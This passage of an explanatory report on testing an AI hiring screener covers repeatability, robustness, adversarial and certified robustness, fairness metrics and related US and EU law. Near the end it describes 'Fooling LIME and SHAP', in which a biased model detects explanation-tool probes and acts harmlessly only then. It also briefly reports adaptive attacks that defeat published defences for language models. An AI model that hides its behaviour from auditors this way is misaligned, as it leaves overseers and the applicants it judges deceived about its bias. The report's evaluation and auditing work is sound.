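"Reliability" is vaguer still. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that its meaning varies between industries. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, describes the operating conditions, and comes with evidence. The claim "our screener is reliable" does none of these. A version that somebody could check would be "fewer than 1% of decisions change when only the layout changes, for English CVs in PDF, measured on version 3.2".

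In the standards series ISO/IEC 24029, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, ISO (2021) gives an overview of methods, ISO (2023) explains how to prove properties mathematically, and ISO (2025), a draft of Part 3, covers statistical tests. Voting on the draft had closed by June 2026. None of the three parts gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Repeatability

A conventional model that scores a row of numbers on one computer should give the same score every time. If even one decision changes between runs, that points to a fault, such as a random setting that nobody held constant. Programs that use a language model to read the CV are less predictable. Such a model picks each word partly at random, and engineers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely word and produce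 the same output, but in practice the output still varies.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why a model can give different answers to the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change how it adds the numbers. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the text. When a model screens job applicants, one applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Testing on a quiet server may make the results look more repeatable than they are in the service employers use.

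*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Longer outputs vary more, according to research cited in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), so a screener that writes a page of reasoning before each decision would probably give less repeatable results than one that only produces a score.

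With free text, it can be hard to tell whether two answers differ in substance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) avoids the problem by repeating multiple-choice questions, whose answers are single letters. The screener's decisions are just as easy to compare. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task five times and calculate:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²

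Here T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs in which the system succeeded at task t. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An applicant whom the screener shortlists in four runs out of five scores 0.36. If that happened to 40 of the 2,000 applicants and the rest got the same decision every time, C would still be high, at 0.987. Because the outcome for those 40 people depended on which run the company used, it should also report how many there were.

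Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Consistency remained low even in the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent has more chances to vary between runs than a CV screener does, so the figures don't apply to CV screening. But the company shouldn't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make its program more repeatable.

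Bisconti and Galisai argue that standards should not require identical outputs. They propose that the provider fix the random settings and software versions for a baseline, then measure how much the important properties vary between runs and between computers. This makes sense for a chatbot, whose answers can differ in wording but agree in substance. It is too lenient for the screener if the property is overall accuracy, which could be 88.5% in every run while different applicants are rejected each time. The company could store each applicant's first result and reuse it, but that would only hide the variation, because the first result would be no better founded than the second.

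### Ordinary disturbances

Suppose the company converts all 2,000 CVs to a two-column layout without changing a word and runs the program again. Sixty decisions change, thirty from right to wrong and thirty from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 88.5% (1,770 of 2,000), although the new layout changed the decision for 3% of applicants.

Two methods in ISO's draft Part 3 would give opposite impressions of this result. The first measures how much performance drops when the disturbance is added, which here is zero. The second counts the cases in which the program doesn't respond as it should, which here are the 60 changed decisions. The draft presents the first as especially useful for conditions outside the system's intended use and the second for conditions within it. Two-column CVs are well within the screener's intended use, so the company should at least count the changes.

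The program can also fail the company's own criterion while its accuracy stays the same. If all 30 new errors were qualified applicants who fell off the shortlist, and all 30 corrections were unqualified applicants who left it, recall would fall from 85.7% to 81.4% (570 / 700), below the 85% target.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing a model's accuracy under disturbance by its accuracy without it, capping the result at 1. Most of the models they tested scored close to 1 when the researchers injected technical faults or changed data formats. However, a model can score 1 even if it succeeds at different tasks with and without the disturbance, because the ratio compares only overall accuracy.

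Counting changed decisions also doesn't require knowing who was qualified, because it only compares two outputs. The company could therefore use 50,000 old CVs without paying recruiters to judge them. It should first run the unaltered CVs twice. If 20 decisions change between those runs, about 20 of the 60 changes seen after reformatting would probably have happened anyway.

The draft requires testers to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it, but gives no figures. As with accuracy, the company has to defend the threshold it chooses. The screener fails if the threshold is 1% and passes if it is 5%.

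The tester must also decide which changes should affect the program's output. The draft's example of a typing-error test swaps neighbouring characters at random. A swap in the word "nurse" is harmless, but one in a date can turn 2012 into 2021 and remove nine years of experience, in which case a different output would be correct. For paired comparisons, the draft recommends "minimal pairs", which differ only in the feature under test. If the software that makes the two-column version also drops a job from the page, the test no longer measures the effect of layout.

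Some edits to an application should change its score. The company could add a licence that the job requires and check that no applicant's score falls. Without tests of this kind, a program can get a high stability score by ignoring its input, for example by rejecting everyone.

Disturbances can combine, so the draft calls for testing each one separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations, such as a scanned two-column CV. Toolkits such as the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* can run some of these tests.

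### Failing safely

If the software that extracts text from PDFs crashes, an AI hiring screener may receive a blank page. The screener can't assess that applicant correctly, but it can pass the application to a recruiter instead of rejecting it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) treats "performs correctly" and "fails safely" as separate audits that need different methods.

Engineers test the second by causing faults on purpose and counting how many end in a rejection. Pan and colleagues argue that a generative system should count as reliable when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. The same rule suits the screener, as long as the company also reports how many cases the screener refers, because a program that referred every application would be safe but useless to the employer.

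Buscemi and colleagues include both a test with deliberate faults and a process check to confirm that a human can take over. The company needs both, because a written procedure for referring unreadable CVs doesn't help if the software rejects them before anyone sees them.

### Deliberate attacks

Random typing errors are unlikely to produce a change that fools a model, but an attacker searches for one. Researchers have studied such attacks most in image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a model mistake one object for another. The tester first sets limits on the attacker, such as how much the image may change, and specifies whether the attacker can see inside the model. The usual metric is robust accuracy, the share of test cases that the model gets right and that no attack within these limits makes it get wrong.

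Measured robust accuracy depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but any attack can miss weaknesses that a stronger one would find. The measured value is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and weaker attacks make the model look more robust.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how misleading evaluations of adversarial robustness had become. They combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, with fixed settings so that nobody had to tune it for each model. A model failed a test case if any of the four attacks succeeded. They ran the package on 49 models from papers that had proposed defences.

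For 48 of the 49 models, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. For the other, the two figures differed by 0.03 percentage points. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of one model for recognising handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.25% to zero, although it read 98.86% of unaltered digits correctly. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test data, so not every small gap is meaningful, but that can't explain a fall to zero.

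Many attacks calculate which small change to the input would shift the model's answer fastest. When the model's confidence is extremely high, the result can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow even though the weakness is still there. One image model in Croce and Hein's study appeared 89% robust against one of the four attacks and 0% robust against two of the others. They found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong.

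AutoAttack is recommended as a minimum test, not a final one, because a stronger attack may later lower a model's measured accuracy. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard, allows for this by listing each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best estimate from any attack.

A fixed test package also can't adapt to a defence designed with that package in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Readers of a robustness score should therefore ask whether the attackers knew about the defence and had time to change their approach.

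ISO's draft Part 3 has only a short clause on measuring this kind of robustness. It suggests measuring the error rate under input changes up to a fixed maximum size. The methods it names include the single attacks that, according to Croce and Hein, most papers had relied on, so a company could follow the clause and still overstate its model's robustness.

A limit on pixel changes can't be applied to a CV. For the screener, the company could instead allow testers to reword an application but not invent facts, and give them 20 attempts each. Suppose they get 117 of the 1,170 correctly rejected applicants onto the shortlist. If no one else changed their CV, the shortlist would grow from 730 people to 847, of whom 600 would be qualified. Precision would fall from 82% to 71%, below the 80% the company required. The report must give the number of attempts, since 200 each might have produced many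 more successes.

### Certified robustness

Some methods avoid the contest between attackers and defenders by proving that no change below a certain size can alter a decision. ISO's Part 2 describes formal methods, which produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, but can be difficult to apply to large networks. Randomised smoothing works for a network of any size, but its guarantee covers a modified classifier and holds with high probability rather than certainty. Earlier researchers introduced the method and proved smaller guarantees for it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest guarantee possible without further assumptions about the model.

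The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs them all through the model and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B, the combined answer cannot change as long as the input moves by less than the radius R:

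R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the noise level σ is 0.5 and the lower bound on the top class's probability is 95%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.645, or about 0.82.

The proof is based on the worst model that could have produced that 95%. For that model, moving the input by a distance d cuts the top answer's probability to Φ(1.645 − d / 0.5). The probability is still about 80% at a distance of 0.4 but falls to 50% at 0.82, beyond which the other answer could become more likely. The proof assumes nothing else about the model, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

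Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates a lower bound from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on the hardware of the time, and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. They used fewer copies to make predictions without certifying a radius, and the method gave no answer when the vote was too close. This happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

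The guarantee also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of images and certifiably right on 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

A radius of 0.82 leaves out a good deal:

- It covers one input. ISO's Part 2 warns that a guarantee for one test sample does not extend to the others.
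- It measures change as straight-line distance. Rotating a photograph slightly can alter thousands of pixels and move the image far outside the radius.
- It guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. A wrong decision can have a large certified radius.
- It applies only to the version that adds noise and takes a vote. If the company certifies that version and sells the original model, the certificate is irrelevant.

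The method is a poor fit for the CV screener. Adding normally distributed noise to words makes no sense, and if the program first turns a CV into numbers, the meaning of the distance depends on the units. If one unit stood for five years of experience, a radius of 0.82 would guarantee the same decision for someone with four more or four fewer years. That would be a defect in a hiring tool, because four years of experience should often change the decision.

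### Choosing which disturbances to test

A test score applies only to the disturbances tested, and a certified radius applies only to the kind and size of change that the proof covers. A screener that handles two-column CVs perfectly may fail on a photograph of a printed page. Averaging the score over a hundred easy disturbances would make it look more impressive but no more relevant. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes that agents encounter in practice.

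The usual reply is that the choice need not be arbitrary. Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list each way a system can fail, its cause and effect, and how to detect it. Pan and colleagues adapt this method to AI. Part of the list for the CV screener might look like this.

| Failure | Cause | Harm | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program misses a job on a two-column CV | Text extraction reads across the columns | A qualified applicant loses an interview | Change only the layout and compare decisions |
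| A scanned CV arrives blank | The extraction software crashes | The program rejects someone whose CV it never received | Cause the crash and count rejections |
| The same CV gets different results | Other users' requests affect the calculation | Chance decides who gets an interview | Repeat runs on a busy server |
| A reworded CV gets through | The program relies on the wording of the job advert | Unqualified applicants take up interviews | Have testers reword CVs without changing the facts |

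Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require a documented link from each hazard to a safeguard and from each safeguard to a test. An assessor could then identify any hazard that has no test, which is impossible if the report contains only a score.

This shows that the tests aren't arbitrary, but they may still be incomplete, because the analysis contains only failures that somebody thought of. ISO's draft Part 3 therefore combines two approaches, one based on working out what could vary in the intended use and the other on problems seen in real data. The second will work less well for the CV screener than for a machine that visibly stops, because wrongful rejections stay hidden unless recruiters review a sample of rejected applications, using the original files.

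The list also needs updating. Pan and colleagues point out that a change to the model, the instructions or a connected tool may make earlier evidence invalid, and that the provider must retest whatever the change affects. For example, a new PDF reader could invalidate the layout results even if the model stays the same.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers also publish what they have not yet tested and a schedule for testing it. A company whose program screens CVs might state that it has never tested the program on photographed ones. An employer whose applicants mostly apply from their phones would then know to test the program on photographed CVs before relying on it.

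## Testing fairness

The CV screener met its accuracy criterion even though it rejected qualified applicants in group B at twice the rate of those in group A. The company has to calculate the results separately for each group to find such differences.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Grazioso (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, notes that neither the Act nor the 2026 amendment specifies how to measure bias. That leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and whoever interprets non-discrimination law. Buscemi and colleagues don't specify how either, since their fairness check only requires the provider to apply metrics across protected groups. The European standard on managing bias is still a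 draft.

### Four measures of group fairness

The most common measures use the same counts as the accuracy test: true and false positives (TP and FP) and true and false negatives (TN and FN). Here n is the number of people in the group.

| Measure | Rate to compare | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | (TP + FP) / n | 420 / 1,000 = 42% | 310 / 1,000 = 31% | 31 / 42 = 0.74 |
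| Equal opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | 360 / 400 = 90% | 240 / 300 = 80% | 10 points apart |
| Equal false-positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | 60 / 600 = 10% | 70 / 700 = 10% | Equal |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | 360 / 420 = 85.7% | 240 / 310 = 77.4% | 8.3 points apart |

The same program on the same day is therefore fair by one measure and unfair by the other three.

Each measure matters to different people. Equal opportunity compares recall (the true-positive rate) between groups and matters most to qualified applicants. The false-positive rate is an unqualified applicant's chance of reaching the shortlist. Predictive parity matters to the recruiter, who sees only the shortlist. Shortlisted applicants from group B are less likely to be qualified than those from group A, and a recruiter who notices this may start to distrust everyone shortlisted from group B, including the 240 who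 are qualified. The selection-rate ratio compares how often each group is shortlisted, regardless of qualifications.

*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) defines individual fairness as giving the same decision to any two people whose data differ only in a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity. The screener would pass this test because the company never gives it data on who belongs to which group.

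Leaving out the protected characteristic did not prevent the gap. Grazioso explains that algorithmic discrimination typically works through proxies, which are information that correlates with a protected characteristic. A graduation year reveals roughly how old someone is, and a long career break is more common among women. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) includes leaving out the characteristic, or "fairness through unawareness", among the recognised fairness criteria, but it is a weak criterion for a program that reads whole CVs.

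### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, a ratio of 0.74 would attract attention under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally regard this as evidence of "adverse impact" (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024). SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, describes the threshold as a practical guide and not a legal definition.

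The guidelines also include exceptions that people tend to leave out when they quote the rule. A difference smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small or if special recruiting made the group's applicants atypical. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability.

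The rule also applies to an employer's real applicants, not to a test set a software company put together. The agencies usually start with the whole selection process, so if interviews brought the two groups' hiring rates close together, the agencies would not normally examine the screener by itself.

In US law, "disparate impact" means that a practice which looks neutral harms one group more than another. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim:

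1. The person who complains shows that a particular hiring practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person who complains can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The four-fifths rule helps only with the first step. Neither a failing ratio of 0.74 nor a passing ratio of 0.81 would prove whether the screener is lawful. Manatt's *EEOC Takes On Title VII and AI*, a law firm's summary of guidance from 2023, reports that the EEOC cautioned employers against treating a pass as proof of compliance.

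Software developers have often ignored this. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how researchers turned one part of discrimination law into a "disparate impact metric" and built it into popular fairness toolkits. AI Fairness 360, for example, has a function of that name, which divides one group's selection rate by another's. This ratio doesn't show whether the practice suits the job or whether a better one exists, so it leaves out the second and third steps. The four-fifths rule was also one of the three problematic measures that Kaye and Dixon looked for in their review of governance tools.

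The ratio works poorly as a general proof of fairness. A perfect screener would shortlist all 700 qualified applicants and nobody else. It would select 40% of group A and 30% of group B, so its ratio would be 0.75 and it would fail.

The real program, however, could pass by shortlisting any 26 more people from group B. This would raise the group's selection rate to 33.6%, exactly four-fifths of group A's 42%. If all 26 were unqualified, the false-positive rate in group B would rise from 10% to 13.7%, and the program would still reject 60 qualified people from that group. The program could also pass without helping anyone in group B, by rejecting another 33 people from group A.

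Picking people because of their group could be illegal. Since 1991, US law has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or cut-offs by race or sex. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, bases its main argument on this conflict. On 9 June 2026 it concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent and so push them towards decisions based on race. According to the Justice Department's summary, employers would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose under the Office's interpretation. The EEOC planned to take final action in November 2026 to rescind its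 interpretive parts of the guidelines from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other agencies could continue to apply them.

Employers would be unwise to stop calculating the ratio. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and Congress put disparate-impact claims into the statute in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) predicts that the liability will outlast the guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel also accepts that statistics can be one piece of evidence for intentional discrimination. New York City's bias-audit law separately requires that such ratios be published.

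### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict who would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and both sides' calculations were correct.

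Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, explained how this could happen. For any group, the rates in the table must satisfy an equation, which can be written like this:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates, PPV is the precision, and p is the base rate, here the share of applicants who are qualified. The false-positive rate is 0.4 / 0.6 × 0.143 / 0.857 × 0.9 = 10% in group A and 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.226 / 0.774 × 0.8 = 10% in group B.

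Suppose engineers raised group B to group A's level of recall and precision. The program would shortlist 270 of the 300 qualified people in group B and 45 of the 700 unqualified ones, a false-positive rate of 6.4%. Group A's rate would still be 10%. When the base rates differ but recall and precision are equal, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the program makes no false positives.

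*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Its three conditions are that the probabilities are calibrated in each group, that qualified people get the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too.

The proof is short. Call the average score of qualified people x and that of unqualified people y. If the scores are calibrated, each group's overall average must equal its base rate:

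0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4 (group A)

0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3 (group B)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives x − y = 1. Because scores run from 0 to 1, x must be 1 and y must be 0, so the program predicts perfectly who is qualified. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

In practice prediction is never perfect, so the size of the conflict depends largely on how much the base rates differ. If 40% of one group and 39% of the other were qualified, the company could come close to satisfying all the fairness criteria.

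These theorems do not excuse every gap. If the screener shortlisted 270 of the 300 qualified people in group B and the same 70 unqualified ones as now, recall would be 90% and the false-positive rate 10% in both groups. Precision in group B would be 79.4%, still below the 85.7% in group A, and that gap really would be unavoidable at those rates. But no theorem requires the program to miss twice as large a share of qualified people in group B. (This improved version would have a selection-rate ratio of 0.81 and pass the four-fifths rule, which the perfect program fails. Its false positives bring the two selection rates closer together.)

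### Choosing which measure should count

Since the measures can't all be equal, somebody has to decide which differences to accept. That is a moral and legal decision about who should bear the program's errors, and more mathematics won't settle it.

There is a good case for using equal opportunity to test hiring software, because it compares how likely qualified applicants in each group are to lose the chance of a job, which is the harm the company ranked first. The acceptance criterion could be "recall differs by no more than five percentage points between groups".

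Equal opportunity relies on the recruiters' judgement of who was qualified, which can be wrong. If they wrongly judged 100 qualified people in group B to be unqualified, and the program shortlisted only ten of them, the test would count the other 90 as correct rejections. Recall in group B would still appear to be 80%, although the program had found only 250 of the 400 qualified people, or 62.5%.

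In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) describe fairness measures that take existing labels as correct as "bias preserving". They argue that these measures need particular justification under EU law, which aims at real equality and not just accurate reproduction of the current situation.

The selection-rate ratio doesn't need labels, so it can indicate a problem even when the labels are biased. But it can also be low because fewer people in group B hold a licence that the job legally requires. It seems sensible to set the limit on equal opportunity and treat a low selection-rate ratio as a reason to check the labels, by having different recruiters judge a sample again.

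The company could close the gap by lowering group B's cut-off score until recall was 90% in both groups. But then two applicants with identical CVs and scores could get different decisions because of their group, which individual fairness forbids. The company could instead find out why the program underrates qualified people in group B and correct the cause, which takes longer but avoids this problem.

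### Fairness measures and EU law

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on algorithmic hiring, explains that courts assess each case on its circumstances, including whether a practice puts people at a "particular disadvantage" because of a protected characteristic. Such a practice may still be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. A program can therefore look fair on a metric and be ruled discriminatory in court, or the reverse. According to the paper, metrics are still useful for identifying risks.

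An employer that used the screener could argue that choosing qualified people is a legitimate aim. That aim might justify the difference in selection rates that even a perfect program would produce, 30% against 40%. The difference in recall seems much harder to justify this way, since rejecting qualified people does not serve the aim. The employer would probably also have to show that no better method was available at a reasonable cost. The four measures can be used as evidence in the legal argument, but none of them is decisive.

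Some unfairness falls outside both the metrics and the law. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that EU non-discrimination law protects only a closed list of grounds, which may not match the groups an algorithm harms. If the screener marked down everyone who used a free CV template, it might mainly hurt poorer applicants, but wealth is not on the EU's list. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2022) considers whether an open list, which lets courts recognise new grounds, or a hybrid of the two would suit algorithms better. An open list would let such applicants take their case to court, but a company could not test in advance for every ground a court might recognise.

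### Getting data on protected characteristics

To calculate any of these measures, the company has to know which group each person belongs to. Ordinary data protection rules apply to data on sex and age. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are among the "special categories" of personal data, which EU law forbids organisations to process unless a specific exception applies.

The AI Act already contained such an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The provider of the screener may use special-category data to detect and correct bias only as far as strictly necessary, and only if it meets six conditions:

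- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the company applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company controls and documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
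- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The European Union's legislators said they extended the permission because the way an organisation uses a system can also cause bias. An employer can now check the screener on its own applicants, although Article 4a doesn't require it to. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare for the high-risk rules, which apply from December 2027. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked for the use of such data to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reports, and the final text keeps the strict wording.

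The fourth condition may make testing difficult, because the software company has the scores and the employer may have the ethnicity data. Read literally, it prevents either from passing special-category data to the other or to an outside auditor. *Co-designing for Compliance* explores one way round this, secure multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The fifth condition prevents the company from keeping the group data indefinitely to repeat an old test. The effect of this is limited, because a new version needs new test applicants anyway.

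Even when a company has permission to use the data, applicants may choose not to provide it. Many people would rather not tell a prospective employer about a disability, and those who don't answer may differ from those who do. Suppose 200 of the 300 qualified people in group B state their group, and the program shortlists 180 of them but only 60 of the 100 who don't. The company would measure recall of 90% in group B, the same as in group A, and conclude there was no gap. It should at least report how many people did not answer and what happened to them.

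Guessing the missing answers from names or addresses is a poor substitute. The guesses will be wrong for some people, often in ways related to the bias being tested, and a guess about someone's ethnicity is probably special-category data too.

### Small groups and combinations of groups

With 2,000 test applicants, the difference between the selection rates, 42% and 31%, is far too large to be chance. But a 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from about 0.66 to 0.83, so the true ratio could be above or below four-fifths.

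To measure a difference in recall to within five points, the company needs about 390 qualified applicants in each group. If a minority made up 3% of qualified applicants, an ordinary sample would need 13,000 qualified people to include 390 from that minority. The company could instead add more members of that minority to the test set, as long as it reported their results separately and kept the additions from distorting the overall accuracy figure. Employers with few applicants can combine several years of data, which the US guidelines allow as evidence when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

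Groups also overlap, and a program can look fair for each characteristic while treating a combination badly. In this separate example, each group contains 100 qualified applicants:

| Qualified applicants shortlisted | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Women | 95 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Both sexes | 170 of 200 (85%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |

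A report that compared men with women, and younger with older people, could show perfect equality even if older women did much worse than older men.

The law has a similar gap. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that combining two grounds does not create a new category of discrimination when neither ground alone establishes discrimination. A company could therefore find a serious problem in its program that is difficult to challenge in court but still worth fixing.

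Testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Six characteristics with two values each make 64 groups, and the 700 qualified applicants would leave about 11 people in each. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per group, about three groups would appear to be treated unfairly by chance alone. A better plan is to choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints or known problems in the industry, and collect data on enough applicants to test those properly.

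### How developers use fairness toolkits

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners to think aloud while they used fairness toolkits, and then surveyed others. The practitioners needed more help adapting the toolkits to their own products and discussing fairness with colleagues. For the screener, those colleagues would include the lawyers and recruiters who know which errors matter.

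Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and analysed how they did it. They found that toolkits could improve or worsen people's practices, depending partly on the practitioners and partly on their organisations. Both studies are small and qualitative, so they can't show how often toolkits do harm, but they suggest that organisations that buy a toolkit also need to train people to use it.

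A toolkit's report also does not show why a gap exists. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) connects the risk of discrimination to three faults in data, and the company could check the screener for each. It could count how many people from group B were in the training data, have a second panel of recruiters judge some of the applicants, and test how well the CVs alone predict an applicant's group. The remedy depends on the fault, since more training data from group B will not help if the recruiters who labelled it were biased.

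Some toolkits can correct the results automatically. But a correction that shortlists more people from group B without identifying the cause could just add the 26 unqualified applicants to the shortlist.

### Harms outside the program's output

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* objects to reducing fairness to optimising a metric and argues for more transparency and accountability. The objection is strong in hiring, where much of the unfairness can happen before or after the program runs. An employer may advertise a job only where one group is likely to see it. Recruiters may interview everyone on the shortlist but hire only people like themselves. A rejected applicant who never learns that software was involved has little chance of challenging the decision.

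Transparency alone would not have revealed the difference between 90% and 80%, so the company still needs the measurements. It should also record how many people from each group drop out at each stage, from seeing the advert to getting an offer. If the online form doesn't work with screen-reading software, blind applicants who rely on it never reach the screener, and none of the four measures changes.

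## Checking explanations, documentation and human oversight

The AI Act has requirements on whether a recruiter understands the CV screener's scores, whether the company's records are true, and whether anyone would notice a wrongful rejection. Tests on the 2,000 applicants can't show any of this. Assessors check it with explanation tools, documents and, much less often, experiments on the people who use the screener.

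### How a Shapley value divides up a prediction

Explanation tools estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP, one of the most popular, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a simplified screener has only two inputs, experience and a licence, and gives one applicant an 85% chance of being qualified. The explanation tool estimates what the screener would predict without an input by replacing that input with values from other applicants and averaging the resulting predictions.

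| Inputs taken from this applicant | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 35% |
| Experience only | 55% |
| Licence only | 45% |
| Both | 85% |

Experience adds 20 points if the tool restores it first (from 35% to 55%) and 40 points if it restores the licence first (from 45% to 85%). The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

Experience: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points

Licence: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points

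Together they make 50 points, which is the gap between this applicant's 85% and the average of 35%. With n inputs, the value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those inputs come from the applicant. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible sets, so tools usually use a sample of them.

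Shapley values depend on which applicants supply the replacement values. If all the other applicants hold the licence, replacing this applicant's licence changes nothing. The starting point is then 45%, experience gets 40 points and the licence gets none, although the program, the applicant and the prediction are the same. A report that gives Shapley values without describing the comparison group is therefore hard to interpret.

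### A biased model with harmless explanations

SHAP swaps inputs, which creates people who could not exist, such as someone who graduated in 2023 and has 25 years' experience. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). LIME makes many altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for them.

The researchers started with models that based their decisions on race or gender alone. They then trained a detector to tell real cases from the altered copies that the explanation tools produce. The combined model made the biased decision when the detector recognised a real case, but based its decision on a harmless input when the detector recognised an altered copy. They tried this on data about COMPAS defendants, American communities and German loan applicants.

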